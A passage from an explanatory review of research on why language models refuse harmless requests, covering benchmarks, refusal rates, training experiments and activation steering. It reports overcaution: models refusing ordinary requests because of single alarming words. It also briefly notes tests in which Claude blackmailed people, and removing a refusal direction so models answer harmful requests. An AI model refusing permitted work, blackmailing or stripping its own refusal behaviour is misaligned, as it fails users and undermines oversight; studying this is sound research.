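By 2024, newer models such as Llama 3 70B could answer nearly all of these questions. *OR-Bench* (Cui, Chiang and colleagues, 2024) therefore used a model to write new prompts. Mixtral 8x7B, an open model with few safety restrictions, produced toxic requests in ten categories and rewrote each one as five prompts meant to sound dangerous but be safe. Three other models voted on whether each prompt was safe, and the 80,000 judged safe were kept. *OR-Bench* also includes Hard-1K, a subset of prompts that at least three of the largest or newest models refused, and a separate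 set of 600 toxic prompts that models should refuse.

Among the 32 models they tested, those that refused more of the toxic prompts also tended to refuse more of the harmless ones (a rank correlation of 0.89, where 1 means an identical order). Refusal rates on Hard-1K ranged from 3% for Llama 3.1 70B to 99.8% for Claude 2.1.

These rates do not measure how often a model refuses ordinary users, because the team chose prompts that models had already refused. Some of the prompts may also deserve refusal. Cui and colleagues estimate that up to about 1.8% of the prompts that pass the vote are toxic. In a set of 80,000, that would be up to about 1,400 prompts, slightly more than Hard-1K contains. Selecting prompts that several models refuse is a good way to collect these toxic ones.

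### False refusal in 2026

Some recent models rarely refuse harmless requests, but the rates depend heavily on the test. For its July 2026 system card for Claude Opus 5, Anthropic used harmless prompts on sensitive subjects in seven languages. *BenchBench-Protocol* (2026) tested models on laboratory procedures. *RefusalBench* (Weidener, Brkić and colleagues, 2026) asked 19 models to help design proteins, changing only the target, from a harmless human protein to one from a dangerous organism. The researchers' company, Applied Scientific Intelligence, publishes the results on a leaderboard. *GlobeBench* (2026) tested how well models can simulate environments in text. Zhang and colleagues tested an open model, Qwen3.5-4B, on Hard-1K.

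| Test | Model | Share refused |
|---|---|---|
| Harmless prompts on sensitive subjects (Anthropic) | Claude Opus 5 | 0.09% |
| Laboratory procedures (*BenchBench-Protocol*) | Claude Opus 5 | 0% |
| | GPT-5.6 Sol | 0% |
| | Gemini 3.6 Flash | 7% |
| Design tasks with harmless proteins (Applied Scientific Intelligence) | Grok 4.20 | 3% |
| | Gemini 3.1 Pro | 4% |
| | Claude Opus 4.6 | 33% |
| Simulated environments (*GlobeBench*) | Claude Opus 5.5 | 41% |
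| | Claude Opus 5 | 64% |
| Hard-1K (Zhang and colleagues) | Qwen3.5-4B | 89% |

Claude Opus 5 refused almost nothing in two of these tests but 64% of the items in *GlobeBench*. Filters outside the model probably account for most of the difference. Anthropic tested the model without the safeguards it adds in production, whereas all 1,044 of the model's refusals in *GlobeBench* came with the same notice about restricted cyber content. Some of those items may have resembled hacking, so not all of the refusals were necessarily false. Weidener and colleagues suspect that something similar caused the high refusal rates of Anthropic's models in their own test. Their judges gave 99.8% of these refusals the same reason code, which suggests a standard response at the point of access more than a judgement about each request.

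The trade-off between the two kinds of error also remains. In June 2026, Anthropic reported that Claude Sonnet 5 refused malicious cyber requests in its coding tool much more reliably than Sonnet 4.6, but also refused more harmless ones.

With a commercial service, it is hard to tell whether the model or a filter has responded to a word, but researchers can run open models without any filter.

### Adding a word that does not belong

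Zhang and colleagues tested how much refusal depends on individual words, using the same eight open models as in their steering experiment. They began with 321 harmful requests that Qwen3.5-4B did not refuse reliably (it refused 39% of the time on average). They inserted one unrelated harm word into each request and changed nothing else. The model answered each version ten times, and another language model identified the refusals.

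In a separate conversation, they showed the model the altered request and asked it to name the word that someone had inserted by accident. Among requests where Qwen3.5-4B named the word with a probability above 90%, refusal still rose by 31 percentage points when the word came at the start, 19 in the middle and 33 at the end.

To compare the models, they used 130 requests that all eight had answered at least some of the time. These are the results with the word at the end:

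| Model | Rise in refusal, all requests | Requests where the model could name the word | Rise in refusal on those |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-0.8B | 10 points | 11 | 13 points (not significant) |
| Qwen3.5-2B | 38 | 6 | 58 |
| Qwen3.5-4B | 37 | 111 | 40 |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 46 | 125 | 47 |
| Qwen3.5-27B | 49 | 127 | 49 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 29 | 57 | 28 |
| Gemma-4-E2B | 18 | 125 | 18 |
| Phi-4-mini | 11 | 100 | 12 |

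Within the Qwen family, the larger models were mostly more sensitive to the extra word. The largest could name it in nearly every request, and its refusals rose the most. The two smallest could rarely name it, so they are a weak test of whether recognising a stray word makes a difference.

The requests were harmful, so the extra refusals were not mistakes. But each request was just as harmful before the researchers added the word, so the models were refusing for a bad reason.

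### Replacing a word in a harmless request

In a second test, Zhang and colleagues replaced words that, unlike the inserted ones, had a function in their sentences. They took prompts from Hard-1K that a model refused but an automatic check had classified as harmless, and replaced one word in each with a synonym that has no association with harm. The refusal rate fell by between 3 points (Llama-3.2-3B) and 28 points (Qwen3.5-4B). When they instead replaced a word that hardly affected the model's activations, the rate changed by at most 2 points, which suggests that the drop came from replacing particular words rather than from rewording in general.

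A model that responds to what a request refers to should pass this test, because a synonym does not change the referent. The eight models seem to fail it if the synonyms kept the meaning, but many may not have. The researchers gave the original and altered prompts to two models that had not helped write them. GPT-6 Luna judged that only 61% of the altered prompts still asked for the same thing, and Claude Haiku 5.5 judged that 79% did, compared with 86% and 97% for the control replacements. On the pairs that both judges accepted, refusal fell by 2 to 16 points. So part of the original effect probably came from changes to the request, but single words still made a difference when the meaning stayed the same. Human readers have not yet checked the synonyms.

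A synonym can also change the apparent intent. A parent may need the same recipe whether they ask how to "trick" a toddler into eating vegetables or how to "encourage" it, but "trick" gives a model slightly more reason to refuse. That could justify a slightly higher refusal rate, but a change of 10 or 20 points is harder to justify when the requests are plainly harmless.

Wording also affects whether models refuse harmful requests. Zhang and colleagues conclude that part of current safety behaviour depends on surface wording rather than on what the user is asking for.

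### What different harm words have in common

To build their steering direction, the researchers had combined every one of their prompts with every word pair, which is called a crossed design. This also let them measure how much the effect of a harm word depends on the particular word and the particular prompt. For each combination, *D* is the difference in activations between the harm word and the neutral word. It splits exactly into four parts:

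*D* = *μ* + *A* + *B* + *I*

- *μ* is the average of *D* over all prompts and words, so it captures what harm words do in general.
- *A* belongs to the prompt. It is the difference between the average for that prompt and *μ*, and it is large if the prompt makes the model unusually sensitive, or insensitive, to harm words of any kind.
- *B* belongs to the word, and is the difference between the average for that word and *μ*.
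- *I* is whatever remains, the effect of this word in this prompt that the other three parts do not predict.

In the model each part is a long list of numbers, but an invented example with single numbers shows how the sum works:

| | "bomb" | "illegal" | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt 1 | 5 | 7 | 6 |
| Prompt 2 | 1 | 7 | 4 |
| Average | 3 | 7 | 5 |

Here *μ* is 5. Prompt 1 averages 6, so its *A* is +1, and "bomb" averages 3, so its *B* is −2. Adding these to *μ* gives a predicted value of 4 for "bomb" in prompt 1. The actual value is 5, so *I* is +1.

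The results for Qwen3.5-4B depended on where in the text the researchers looked. At the position of the harm word, 70% to 88% of the difference was specific to that word and barely predicted whether the model would refuse. This is to be expected, because a model has to tell "bomb" from "illegal" before it can process either.

Just before the reply, the effects of the words had converged. The shared part *μ* now made up 30% of the difference (by squared length), compared with 15% for the part specific to each word. For 21 of the 24 words, the average effect pointed in nearly the same direction as *μ*. The exceptions were "rifle", "bomb" and "grenade", which also had the weakest effects on refusal.

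The researchers also checked that the shared part did not depend on the particular prompts and words used to calculate it, by recalculating it without some of them and testing it on those they had left out. The further a harm word moved the activations along the direction, the more refusal tended to rise, with a rank correlation of 0.65 after they adjusted for differences between prompts and between words. The direction therefore predicts refusal well, although other experiments suggest that models may represent harmfulness along a separate direction.

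The convergence does not show whether the direction represents danger, because training could have attached the same response to all of these words. Zhang and colleagues did not compare the models with their versions before safety training, so they cannot tell whether that training created the direction. However, the choice of training examples does affect false refusal.

### Attention or later processing

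A language model's layers typically contain attention and a feed-forward network. Attention carries information from earlier words to later positions and gives some words more weight than others. The feed-forward network then transforms the information at each position separately. An alarming word could get its influence through either component.

In *Navigating the OverKill in Large Language Models*, Shi, Wang and colleagues (2024) concluded that Llama 2 7B and Vicuna 7B judge a question's safety from its harmful words and neglect the rest of the sentence. They asked both models to classify XSTest questions as safe or unsafe, then measured each word's contribution to the answer by multiplying the attention the word received by how much a small change in that attention would alter the model's error. The word "kill" contributed about as much when the question was about a Python process as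 when it was about a person. Adding an instruction that stressed safety made the harmful words contribute more.

However, a model without any shortcut could produce the same result. It would still have to use the word "kill" to interpret either question, because the answer depends on how the verb combines with its object. The measure shows how much the word mattered but not how the model combined it with the other words.

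The same team's behavioural evidence is more convincing. They took ordinary factual questions, none of which the models had refused, and replaced a random word in each with a placeholder named after a harmful word, such as "unethical". This made the questions harder to understand but hardly more dangerous. On one set of questions, the three Llama 2 models they tested then refused every question, while GPT-4 refused 10%.

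Zhang and colleagues traced the shift towards refusal in Qwen3.5-4B and found that, just before the reply, the model attended no more to harm words than to the neutral words paired with them. Feed-forward networks produced 73% of the shift, and nearly all of it arose in the second half of the model's layers. Direct attention to the harm word contributed about 1%.

Feed-forward networks cannot make a harm word trigger refusal on their own, because they work on one position at a time and attention must first carry information from the word to the start of the reply. The information attention can carry from a harm word differs from what it can carry from a neutral one, and a classifier could use it to tell the two apart with 92% to 98% accuracy. A plausible summary is that attention carries information from harm words much as it does from other words, and later feed-forward networks use that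 information to make refusal more likely.

Both accounts could be right about the models they describe. Shi and colleagues studied older models that use standard attention in every layer, and examined them as they classified questions. Zhang and colleagues examined Qwen3.5-4B as it was about to answer. This model uses standard attention in only 8 of its 32 layers and a newer mechanism in the other 24. Zhang and colleagues traced only this model, so the other seven may work differently.

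### Whether the response is a reflex

These results might mean that the model refuses whenever a prompt contains an alarming word, whatever the user is asking for. If so, a word should have much the same effect wherever it appears.

How far a word moves a model toward refusal depends on the prompt it is added to. Zhang and colleagues added each of 71,583 words to the end of harmless prompts and measured how far it moved Qwen3.5-4B along the refusal direction. On prompts that the model already tended to refuse, "hack" moved it further than 99% of words did, but on ordinary prompts it moved it further than only 49%. "Gun" fell from the 98th percentile to the 65th. The rankings from the two kinds of prompt agreed only weakly (a correlation of 0.32).

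The models also responded differently to the same word in different questions. "Kill" had the strongest effect of any word in both the harmless and the dangerous XSTest questions. Yet when one question was picked at random from each group, the dangerous one was further along the direction at least 94% of the time. A program that only checked for "kill" could not separate the groups this well, though one that had learned many combinations of words might.

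Another experiment suggests that the model interprets the extra word. The researchers took the ten words that had most changed how often Qwen3.5-4B refused ordinary prompts, mostly sexual terms and slurs, and added each one to 20 harmless prompts that the model almost never refused. Refusal rose by 37 points compared with neutral words, and 98.6% of the refusals treated the added word as part of the user's request.

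If a user asks for a packing list and the message happens to end in a sexual term, the model may misread it as a request for something sexual and decline. The refusal would make sense if that reading were correct. This also helps explain how a model can name a stray word in one conversation and still refuse because of it in another. In the first, the model knows there is an accidental word to find, while in the second any word could be part of the request.

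The 98.6% figure is weaker evidence than it looks, partly because it comes from one model and ten words. The model also writes its explanation after its activations have shifted towards refusing. Even if a reflex had caused the refusal, the model would still need something objectionable to mention, and the added word was the only candidate. The replies in which the model complied would be better evidence. If it usually tried to work the added word into those too, it must have misread the request whether or not it refused.

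A misreading of this kind would still require only a limited understanding of the word. The model has to associate a sexual term with sexual content, and sexual content with refusal. It could learn both associations from text without representing anything about the people such content might harm.

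## What models learn from stock refusals and from reasons

A typical refusal combines a refusal statement, which is a stock sentence such as "I can't help with that", with a rationale, which explains why the request is harmful. Safety datasets usually contain both. Kim and Kim sampled 256 answers from the dataset they used and found that 222 began with a refusal statement and then gave a rationale.

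A refusal statement reads much the same whether the user asked about explosives or fraud, so a model may be able to learn when to produce it from alarming words alone. A rationale has to fit the request, so learning to write one may force the model to use more of what the user wrote.

### The same requests with different answers

Kim and Kim separated the two parts in an experiment on Llama 3.1 8B, Mistral 7B, Gemma 2 9B and Qwen2.5 7B. They used the base versions so that earlier instruction tuning would not interfere. They trained every model on the same 256 harmful requests and the same ordinary ones, and varied only the answers to the harmful requests.

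Some models were trained on only the refusal statement, some on only the rationale, and some on both, with the statement at the beginning, in the middle or at the end. Two more versions had only a rationale, which was either specific to the request or generic. For a request about making counterfeit money, the specific rationale began "Counterfeiting money is illegal", and the generic one began "Engaging in this kind of behavior is illegal".

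A model trained only on rationales can still decline a harmful request. When asked how to blow up a house, the Llama model trained this way replied that doing so is illegal and dangerous, and gave no instructions. It then explained how to blow up a balloon. The Llama model trained on refusals and rationales refused both requests.

The table shows how often two of the models complied with XSTest's harmless questions and with harmful requests from AdvBench and MaliciousInstruct. Another language model judged the answers, and on the harmless questions it counted evasive or partial help as a refusal.

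| Answers in training | Llama: XSTest | Llama: AdvBench | Llama: Malicious-Instruct | Mistral: XSTest | Mistral: AdvBench | Mistral: Malicious-Instruct |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both, statement first | 39% | 2% | 2% | 49% | 1% | 0% |
| Both, statement in the middle | 58% | 3% | 3% | 57% | 3% | 2% |
| Both, statement last | 60% | 2% | 4% | 60% | 3% | 2% |
| Statement only | 48% | 3% | 2% | 56% | 5% | 1% |
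| Rationale only | 71% | 2% | 6% | 75% | 4% | 6% |
| Generic rationale | 66% | 3% | 2% | 69% | 4% | 3% |
| Request-specific rationale | 80% | 4% | 5% | 83% | 6% | 8% |

Llama answered 39% of the harmless questions after training on refusal statements and rationales together, and 71% after training on rationales alone. Its compliance with AdvBench's harmful requests stayed at 2%. Gemma and Qwen showed the same pattern.

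The gain may come with a small loss of safety, since compliance with MaliciousInstruct rose from 2% to 6% for Llama and from 0% to 6% for Mistral. But these rises nearly vanished when GPT-5.1 classified the same kinds of answers, with rates of 2% and 0% for the rationale-only models. Answers without an explicit "no" are probably harder to classify, so differences of a few points deserve little weight.

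Rationales are longer than refusal statements, and a model might learn more from longer answers. Kim and Kim therefore cut each rationale to its first sentence, which made it about as long as a refusal statement. After training on these shortened rationales, Llama answered 74% of the harmless questions, slightly more than with the full rationales. The pattern also held in larger models. Llama 3.1 70B answered 38% after training on refusal statements alone, 50% after training on both parts and 75% after training on rationales alone.

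More safety data widened the gap. When the number of harmful requests in the training data rose from 256 to 2,048, the smaller Llama model's compliance with harmless questions fell from 48% to 16% if the answers contained only refusal statements, but only from 71% to 70% if they contained only rationales. Rationales protected the other models less well. Qwen's compliance, for example, fell from 65% to 54%.

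All this training was much simpler than what commercial developers do, so the experiment is better evidence about what models learn from each part of a refusal than about how often released models refuse. Meta's instruction-tuned version of the smaller Llama model answered 85% of the harmless questions, more than any experimental version, though it also complied with 7% of the harmful requests in AdvBench.

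### A polite opening with the same effect

The words "I can't" might make models refuse harmless questions because of what the words mean, or just because they open every answer to a harmful request. To find out, Kim and Kim added "Thank you for asking!" to the start of each rationale-only answer. Llama's compliance with the harmless questions fell from 71% to 44%, close to its 39% with refusal statements. Compliance fell in all four models when the polite opening was added.

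One test question was how best to fix a crack in a pipe. The Llama model trained on plain rationales recommended epoxy putty and explained how to apply it. The model with the polite opening thanked the user, warned that working with pipes can be dangerous, and suggested calling a plumber.

Only the answers to harmful requests began with "Thank you for asking!", so the phrase became a marker of such answers, even though nothing in its wording calls for caution. Once the model had written the phrase, a warning was the most likely continuation.

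If a fixed opening causes the problem, varying it should help. Kim and Kim replaced the refusal statements with 15 different wordings, some formal and some sympathetic. Llama's compliance rose from 39% to 55%, well below the 71% without any refusal statement. Gemma's compliance stayed at 44%, and Mistral became less safe, complying with 10% of AdvBench's harmful prompts. The wordings still have a lot in common, so the models may have learned them as versions of one response.

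### Tying the refusal to a single word

In the closest thing to a conditioning experiment in this work, Kim and Kim prepared 256 harmful requests, about 51 for each of the words "drug", "kill", "money", "steal" and "shoot". They gave every request a rationale but added a refusal statement to the answers for only one word. For example, the training data might include a refusal statement whenever a harmful request contained "shoot", but never when it contained "steal".

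They made one such version for each of the five words and tested each version on 250 harmless questions, 50 per word, such as where to shoot a good photo. Compliance should have changed about equally for all five words if the model had learned a general lesson about harm, but fallen mainly for the chosen word if the refusal had become attached to that word.

These are the average results over the five words:

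| Model | No refusal statements | Refusal statements tied to another word | Refusal statements tied to the word in the question |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 75% | 72% | 61% |
| Mistral 7B | 76% | 71% | 56% |
| Gemma 2 9B | 67% | 58% | 48% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 59% | 53% | 44% |

Compliance was lowest when the question contained the chosen word. Individual results are noisy, because a change of six percentage points is only three questions out of 50. But in all 20 combinations of model and word, compliance was lower than the average for versions tied to other words.

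Kim and Kim say that compliance for the other words stayed largely the same. The averages suggest that this is only roughly true, because compliance for those words also fell, by up to 9 points in Gemma. The drop is clearest in Llama's answers to questions about "money". Llama complied with 60% of them when the training contained no refusal statements and with 42% when the statements were tied to any of the other four words. Tying the statements to "money" itself lowered compliance only a little further, to 36%, so the effect was only partly specific to the chosen word.

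The harmful requests and the reasons were the same in every version, so the difference must come from pairing one word with the refusal statement. The model then gave the same response to harmless uses of that word. This test can't show whether the model attached the response to the word itself or to its subject. A harmless question containing "drug" may well be about medicines, which are related to the drugs in the harmful requests. Testing questions about the same subjects without the five words would help distinguish the two explanations.

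Training can also give a word a new effect without changing its ordinary use. Wang, Dravid and colleagues (2026), in *Base Models Can Reason By Taking a Cue From Training Data*, studied Olmo 3 7B, an open model whose training data is public. Worked solutions in this data often begin with "Okay", and the model solves more mathematics problems when made to start its answer with that word. The researchers replaced "okay" with "chicken" throughout the data for a later stage of training and reran that stage. When made to start with "Chicken", the retrained model solved 37% of the problems, compared with 2% for a model trained on the unedited data.

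The retrained model could still use "chicken" to refer to a bird or to food. So a model can use a word correctly in conversation even if the same word, in another position, triggers behaviour unrelated to its meaning.

### How the first few words settle the rest

Each token that a model writes affects the ones that follow, so the chance of a refusal depends on how the answer begins:

P(refusal) = P(apology) × P(refusal after an apology) + P(other opening) × P(refusal after another opening)

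Suppose a base model opens with an apology for 10% of harmful requests. It refuses 99% of the time after an apology and 20% of the time otherwise, so it refuses about 28% of harmful requests overall. If training raises the share of apologies to 95% and changes nothing else, the model refuses about 95% of harmful requests. It looks much safer, but it still refuses only 20% of the time when it doesn't open with an apology.

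Qi, Panda and colleagues (2024), in *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep*, argued that safety training works largely by changing the first few tokens of a response. They gave 330 harmful instructions to the base version of Llama 2 7B, which produced harmful answers to 69% of them. When they started the model's response with "I apologize, but I cannot", the figure fell to 2%. For Gemma 7B it fell from 85% to 1%. Both base models had presumably learned from ordinary text that people who start by declining do not go on to help.

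The team also gave the safety-trained and base versions the same harmful text and measured how much their next-token predictions differed. The difference was largest at the first few tokens. One likely reason is that people who write training examples hardly ever write an answer that starts to help and then stops. When the team added such examples, the resulting model was often more robust.

Qi and colleagues used harmful instructions, so their result does not show whether an apologetic opening also makes a model refuse harmless requests. Wang and colleagues tested this on the base version of Olmo 3 7B with the questions from XSTest. They supplied different openings for the model's answers and collected eight answers to each question. After "I'm sorry", the model refused both harmful and harmless requests. It refused in all but seven of roughly 1,600 answers to harmful requests. It also refused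 to say how to kill a Python process in seven of eight attempts, although it never refused this question without a supplied opening.

This helps explain why the position of the refusal statement mattered in Kim and Kim's study. If the statement comes first, the model has to choose between helping and declining before it writes anything about the request, and must then justify that choice in the rationale. If the statement comes last, the model writes about the request first and may find nothing to object to.

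An opening can make the model refuse more harmful requests without refusing more harmless ones. When Olmo's answer started with a full stop, a blank line and "Okay", it refused 82% of the harmful requests and 4% of the harmless ones, compared with 56% and 6% without a set opening. After the "Okay" opening, its answers to harmful requests typically began by noting what the user was asking for, and one called the request "serious and illegal". But when a space replaced the full stop and blank line, the model refused only 38% of the harmful requests.

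The difference in punctuation and spacing affects what kind of text is likely to follow, though it has no bearing on harm. This is because most of the machine-written reasoning in Olmo's training data starts a paragraph with "Okay", while "Okay" in the middle of a line more often signals agreement. The selective refusals after a blank line seem to come from reasoning about the request, which the opening only makes more likely. In the base versions of Qwen3 4B and 14B, the same opening made refusals of harmful requests less common, so it has no fixed meaning across models.

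### Whether reasons teach meaning

A model trained on rationales may distinguish blowing up a house from blowing up a balloon because it has learned something about harm. Other possible explanations are that it learned better cues or just avoided learning a bad one.

Kim and Kim favour an explanation in terms of meaning. They measured how uncertain each model was about the first token of its answer, using entropy:

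H = −Σ p × log *p*

Here *p* is the probability of each possible token, and *H* is close to zero when the model is almost certain. They then blanked out each word of a question in turn to find which one affected this uncertainty most. For 79 harmless questions from XSTest, they judged by hand whether that word was important to the meaning. It was important in 78 questions for the Llama model trained on rationales, and in seven for the model trained on both parts. For the latter model, the most influential word was a risky word in 48 questions and a word with little content in the other 24.

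These numbers are weaker evidence than they appear. A model trained on rationales tends to begin with the subject of the request, as in "Blowing up a balloon can be a fun and easy activity", so its first token depends on words that name the subject, whether or not the model has assessed any danger. For a model trained on refusal statements, the first token determines whether the response opens with an apology, so words that bear on refusal have more influence there.

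Across the four models, replacing the usual two-part refusal with a generic rationale raised compliance with XSTest's harmless questions by 16 to 27 points. Using a rationale that named the requested act added another 12 to 14 points. So more of the improvement came from removing the stock refusal than from tying the reason to the request.

The added benefit of naming the act need not come from meaning either. A model trained on "Counterfeiting money is illegal" may associate the warning with "counterfeit" and "money" together, rather than a refusal with "money" alone. That pair of words occurs in fewer harmless questions than "money" does, so the model can make fewer mistakes while still relying on a word cue.

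If rationales taught the models more about harm, the models should also get better at recognising harmful requests in unfamiliar wording. Kim and Kim tested the models on four further collections of harmful requests, many of them disguised. Llama complied with 20% on average after training on rationales alone and 21% after training on both parts, and the difference was just as small in the other three models. Rationales made the models better at accepting harmless requests but hardly any better at spotting harmful ones.

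A plausible explanation is that the models had already learned in their initial training that balloons are harmless and counterfeiting is a crime, since a few hundred safety examples could hardly teach them this. Stock refusals may have let them refuse without using that knowledge, while rationales made them more likely to use it. This fits another experiment, in which Kim and Kim put a few example conversations in the prompt instead of training the models. Base Llama answered 52% of the harmless questions when the examples contained both parts of a refusal, and 81% when they contained only rationales.

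Researchers could test this by pairing each harmful request in the training data with a sensible rationale from a different request. If compliance with harmless questions stayed high, the content of the reasons would matter less than the lack of a fixed opening. If compliance fell, the models must have learned something from the match between request and reason.

### Refusing because of a stated belief

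Another approach is to teach a model what is wrong without showing it a moral refusal. The pseudonymous writer 1a3orn tried this on a 12-billion-parameter Mistral base model in *Ethics-Based Refusals Without Ethics-Based Refusal Training* (2025). 1a3orn first chose Catholic teaching, to avoid rules that chatbots commonly follow.

The training set had 6,000 questions and answers. Of these, 45% were on ordinary subjects such as geography, and another 45% had answers from a Catholic point of view. The remaining 10% were refusals, for reasons such as the question being gibberish or needing live information. None of the training answers was a refusal on moral grounds.

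The resulting model refused 80% of about 40 requests that conflict with Catholic teaching, such as a request for arguments in favour of abortion. It also refused 8% of 40 requests meant to be unrelated to that teaching. When trained without the non-moral refusals, the model refused only 17% of the conflicting requests and avoided answering another 17%. It seems to have needed examples of how to decline, even though those examples gave it no moral reason to do so.

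The model's pretraining data probably included some of the large amount of writing about what Catholics refuse to do, so 1a3orn invented a religion, Gramenism, which reveres grass and forbids monocultures such as single-grain bread and lawns of only one grass. After training on about 12,000 examples, half of them ordinary questions or non-moral refusals, the model refused about 60% of requests that violated the religion.

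The Gramenism result suggests that a model can derive a refusal it has never seen from a stated belief. But some of the requests were for insults to the religion, which a model could refuse without knowing what the religion forbids. Even the request for a monoculture lawn contained a word that the training answers repeatedly condemned. A request for single-grain bread better tested whether the model could apply the rule, and the model failed. It supplied a recipe and said that such bread honours "the divine unity of one grain".

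1a3orn calls the experiments preliminary. They used two small models, and 1a3orn wrote the test questions and used a language model to classify the answers. The invented religion also shows how far this kind of learning can go without contact with the things concerned, because everything the model had learned about why a lawn might be sinful came from text.

### Explanations in laboratory training

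Anthropic's *Teaching Claude Why* (2026) reports similar benefits from explanations in Claude's training, though it is more about harmful actions than refusals. Its tests include situations where the model could blackmail someone. Training on very similar situations made blackmail much less common, but Anthropic found no improvement on a broader assessment not used in training.

In a more technical account, Anthropic points out that such training can even be risky, because once the model passes the familiar test, its other faults become harder to detect. Training that had Claude explain why some actions are better than others worked better. According to *Anthropic Says Teaching Why Beats Teaching What*, a summary by the website Clauday, the blackmail rate fell from 22% to 15% when the training answers showed only good behaviour, and to 3% when they also included ethical deliberation.

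The company also trained Claude on conversations in which users faced an ethical dilemma and asked for advice. About 3 million tokens of this material improved its test results as much as 84 million tokens of situations that resembled the test. Because the user faced the dilemma, Claude could not have passed the test by copying its behaviour from these conversations. This is better evidence of a general lesson than anything in the experiments on small models, though it comes from the developer's own tests. However, a general lesson about what to approve of need not include a representation of the harm.

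Reasons can also change what a model learns from the same demonstrations. Li, Wichers and colleagues (2026), working with Anthropic, trained models on machine-written documents about the models' intended values before fine-tuning them. Two models trained on different documents could go through identical fine-tuning and still end up with different values. What a model learns from a set of training refusals therefore depends partly on the other text it was trained on.

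## Whether models represent harm separately from refusal

When a model declines a dangerous request, its activations could reflect the danger, the coming refusal, or both. Most requests don't help researchers tell these apart, because models usually decline the dangerous ones and answer the others. They have made some progress by reading activations at more than one point in the text and focusing on the requests that models get wrong.

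### One direction for refusal

In 2024, Arditi and colleagues reported that a single direction controls refusal in 13 open chat models with 1.8 to 72 billion parameters. They averaged each model's activations just before its reply, once over harmful instructions and once over harmless ones, and subtracted:

*r* = mean(harmful) − mean(harmless)

When researchers removed a direction linked to refusal from language models' activations, the models refused far fewer harmful requests. Adding the direction made the models refuse harmless requests too. *Over-Refusal and Representation Subspaces* (2026) describes a replication of the removal result, in which refusals of harmful requests fell from 68% to 20%.

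The harmful and harmless instructions differ both in how dangerous they are and in how the model is about to respond, so *r* could represent either difference. The direction that Zhang and colleagues built from single harm words has the same ambiguity. *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately* (Zhao, Huang and colleagues, 2025) reports that researchers often assumed that *r* encodes harmfulness, and that removing it makes a model represent a request as harmless.

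### Two places to read the activations

Zhao and colleagues tested this assumption on the chat versions of Llama 2 7B, Llama 3 8B and Qwen2 7B. Chat software puts each message in a template that adds a few markers after the user's last word to show that the user has finished and the model should reply. The researchers read the activations at the last token of the user's instruction and at the last marker. Attention gives both positions access to the whole instruction.

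The models refused less when these closing markers were missing. Llama 3's refusal rate on AdvBench's harmful requests fell from 96% to 59%, and the other two models' rates fell by 15 to 17 percentage points. The markers contain no information about the request, so part of the processing that leads to refusal seems to happen only after the models have read it.

To compare the two positions, the team gave each request a score:

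*s* = cos(*h*, *R*) − cos(*h*, *A*)

Here *h* is the activation vector for the request, *R* is the average vector for harmful requests that the model refused, and *A* is the average for harmless requests that it answered. The cosine of two vectors is 1 if they point the same way and 0 if they are at right angles. A hypothetical request with a cosine of 0.8 with *R* and 0.5 with *A* would score 0.8 − 0.5 = +0.3, so it is closer to the refused harmful requests than to the answered harmless ones.

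A positive score could mean that the activations track harm or that they track refusal. Only the model's mistakes can show which it is:

| Request | Score if activations track harm | Score if activations track refusal |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful, refused | Positive | Positive |
| Harmless, answered | Negative | Negative |
| Harmless, refused | Negative | Positive |
| Harmful, answered | Positive | Negative |

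The wrongly refused requests came from XSTest. For example, Llama 3 refused to explain how to "strangle options", although a strangle is a type of options trade.

At the end of the instruction, the average scores for both kinds of mistake matched the harm column in all three models. At the last marker, they matched the refusal column, though in Llama 2 only in the later layers. The models seem to represent first whether a request is harmful and then, a few tokens later, whether they will refuse it.

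The choice of requests may explain part of this reversal. The team built *R* from AdvBench and a similar collection. Models that had the closing markers refused almost everything in these two collections, so the team also searched a third for harmful requests that the models would answer. Without the markers, such requests were easier to find in the first two. The answered requests used for the first position may therefore have been closer in wording to *R* than those used for the second. The false refusals are better evidence, because they came from XSTest for both positions and still switched groups between positions.

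Average scores can also hide many exceptions. In a later test, the researchers averaged the score at the end of the instruction over all layers and used its sign to classify new requests:

| Model | Harmless but refused: classified as harmless | Harmful but answered: classified as harmful |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | 100% | 94% |
| Llama 3 8B | 79% | 59% |
| Qwen2 7B | 92% | 55% |

When these models refused a harmless question, they had usually represented it as more like a harmless request than a harmful one. The representation was right, but the refusal did not depend on it. This explanation works less well for harmful requests that the models answered. In Llama 3 and Qwen2, the score failed to identify more than 40% of these requests as harmful, so many of these failures may have started with an incorrect representation.

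### Asking the model whether a request could cause harm

The scores show only that the activations carry information about harm. Zhao and colleagues used steering to test whether the models use that information. They computed a harmfulness direction at the end of the instruction and a refusal direction at the last marker, each by subtracting one group's average activation from the other's. In Llama 2, the two directions had a cosine similarity of only about 0.1.

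Adding either direction could make a model refuse harmless requests. In Llama 3, the harmfulness direction led to refusals of up to 94% of them, and the refusal direction up to 100%. The harmfulness direction was much less effective in the other two models. But it is unclear from a refusal whether the model now represents the request as harmful or is only more inclined to refuse. The team therefore designed a task in which these two possibilities lead to different answers.

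The researchers started with a harmless instruction, such as how to kill the lights in a room. They added a question asking whether the prompt could cause harm, and told the model to answer "Certainly" if it could and "No" otherwise. Without steering, the right answer is "No", which models also use to refuse. If the harmfulness direction represents harm, adding it should make the model answer "Certainly", a word that normally introduces help. Adding the refusal direction should leave the answer at "No". For harmful instructions, the researchers subtracted the directions instead.

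| Instruction | Steering | Predicted answer |
|---|---|---|
| Harmless | Towards harm | "Certainly" |
| Harmless | Towards refusal | "No" |
| Harmful | Away from harm | "No" |
| Harmful | Away from refusal | "Certainly" |

Qwen2's answers generally matched all four predictions. The results were similar in the other models, although the team had to adapt the wording of the question because small models sometimes responded to the original instruction instead.

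The results for the harmfulness direction are convincing. The direction made "No" less likely, whereas it would have made "No" more likely if it only pushed the model towards declining. Changing the model's internal state also made it give a wrong answer about an innocent request, which comes close to meeting the requirement that a representation be able to misrepresent.

The results for the refusal direction are harder to interpret. A push towards refusal would produce "No" whatever the model's judgement of the danger, so an unchanged "No" cannot show that the judgement stayed the same. The researchers also added the harmfulness direction only before the question, but they added the refusal direction to every token, including the closing markers, because it had almost no effect before the question. That makes sense if refusal arises at the markers, but it also means that the refusal direction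 acted where the model produced its answer. Asking for a neutral reply, such as "A" or "B", would remove the link between the word "No" and refusing.

### Different harms and different refusals

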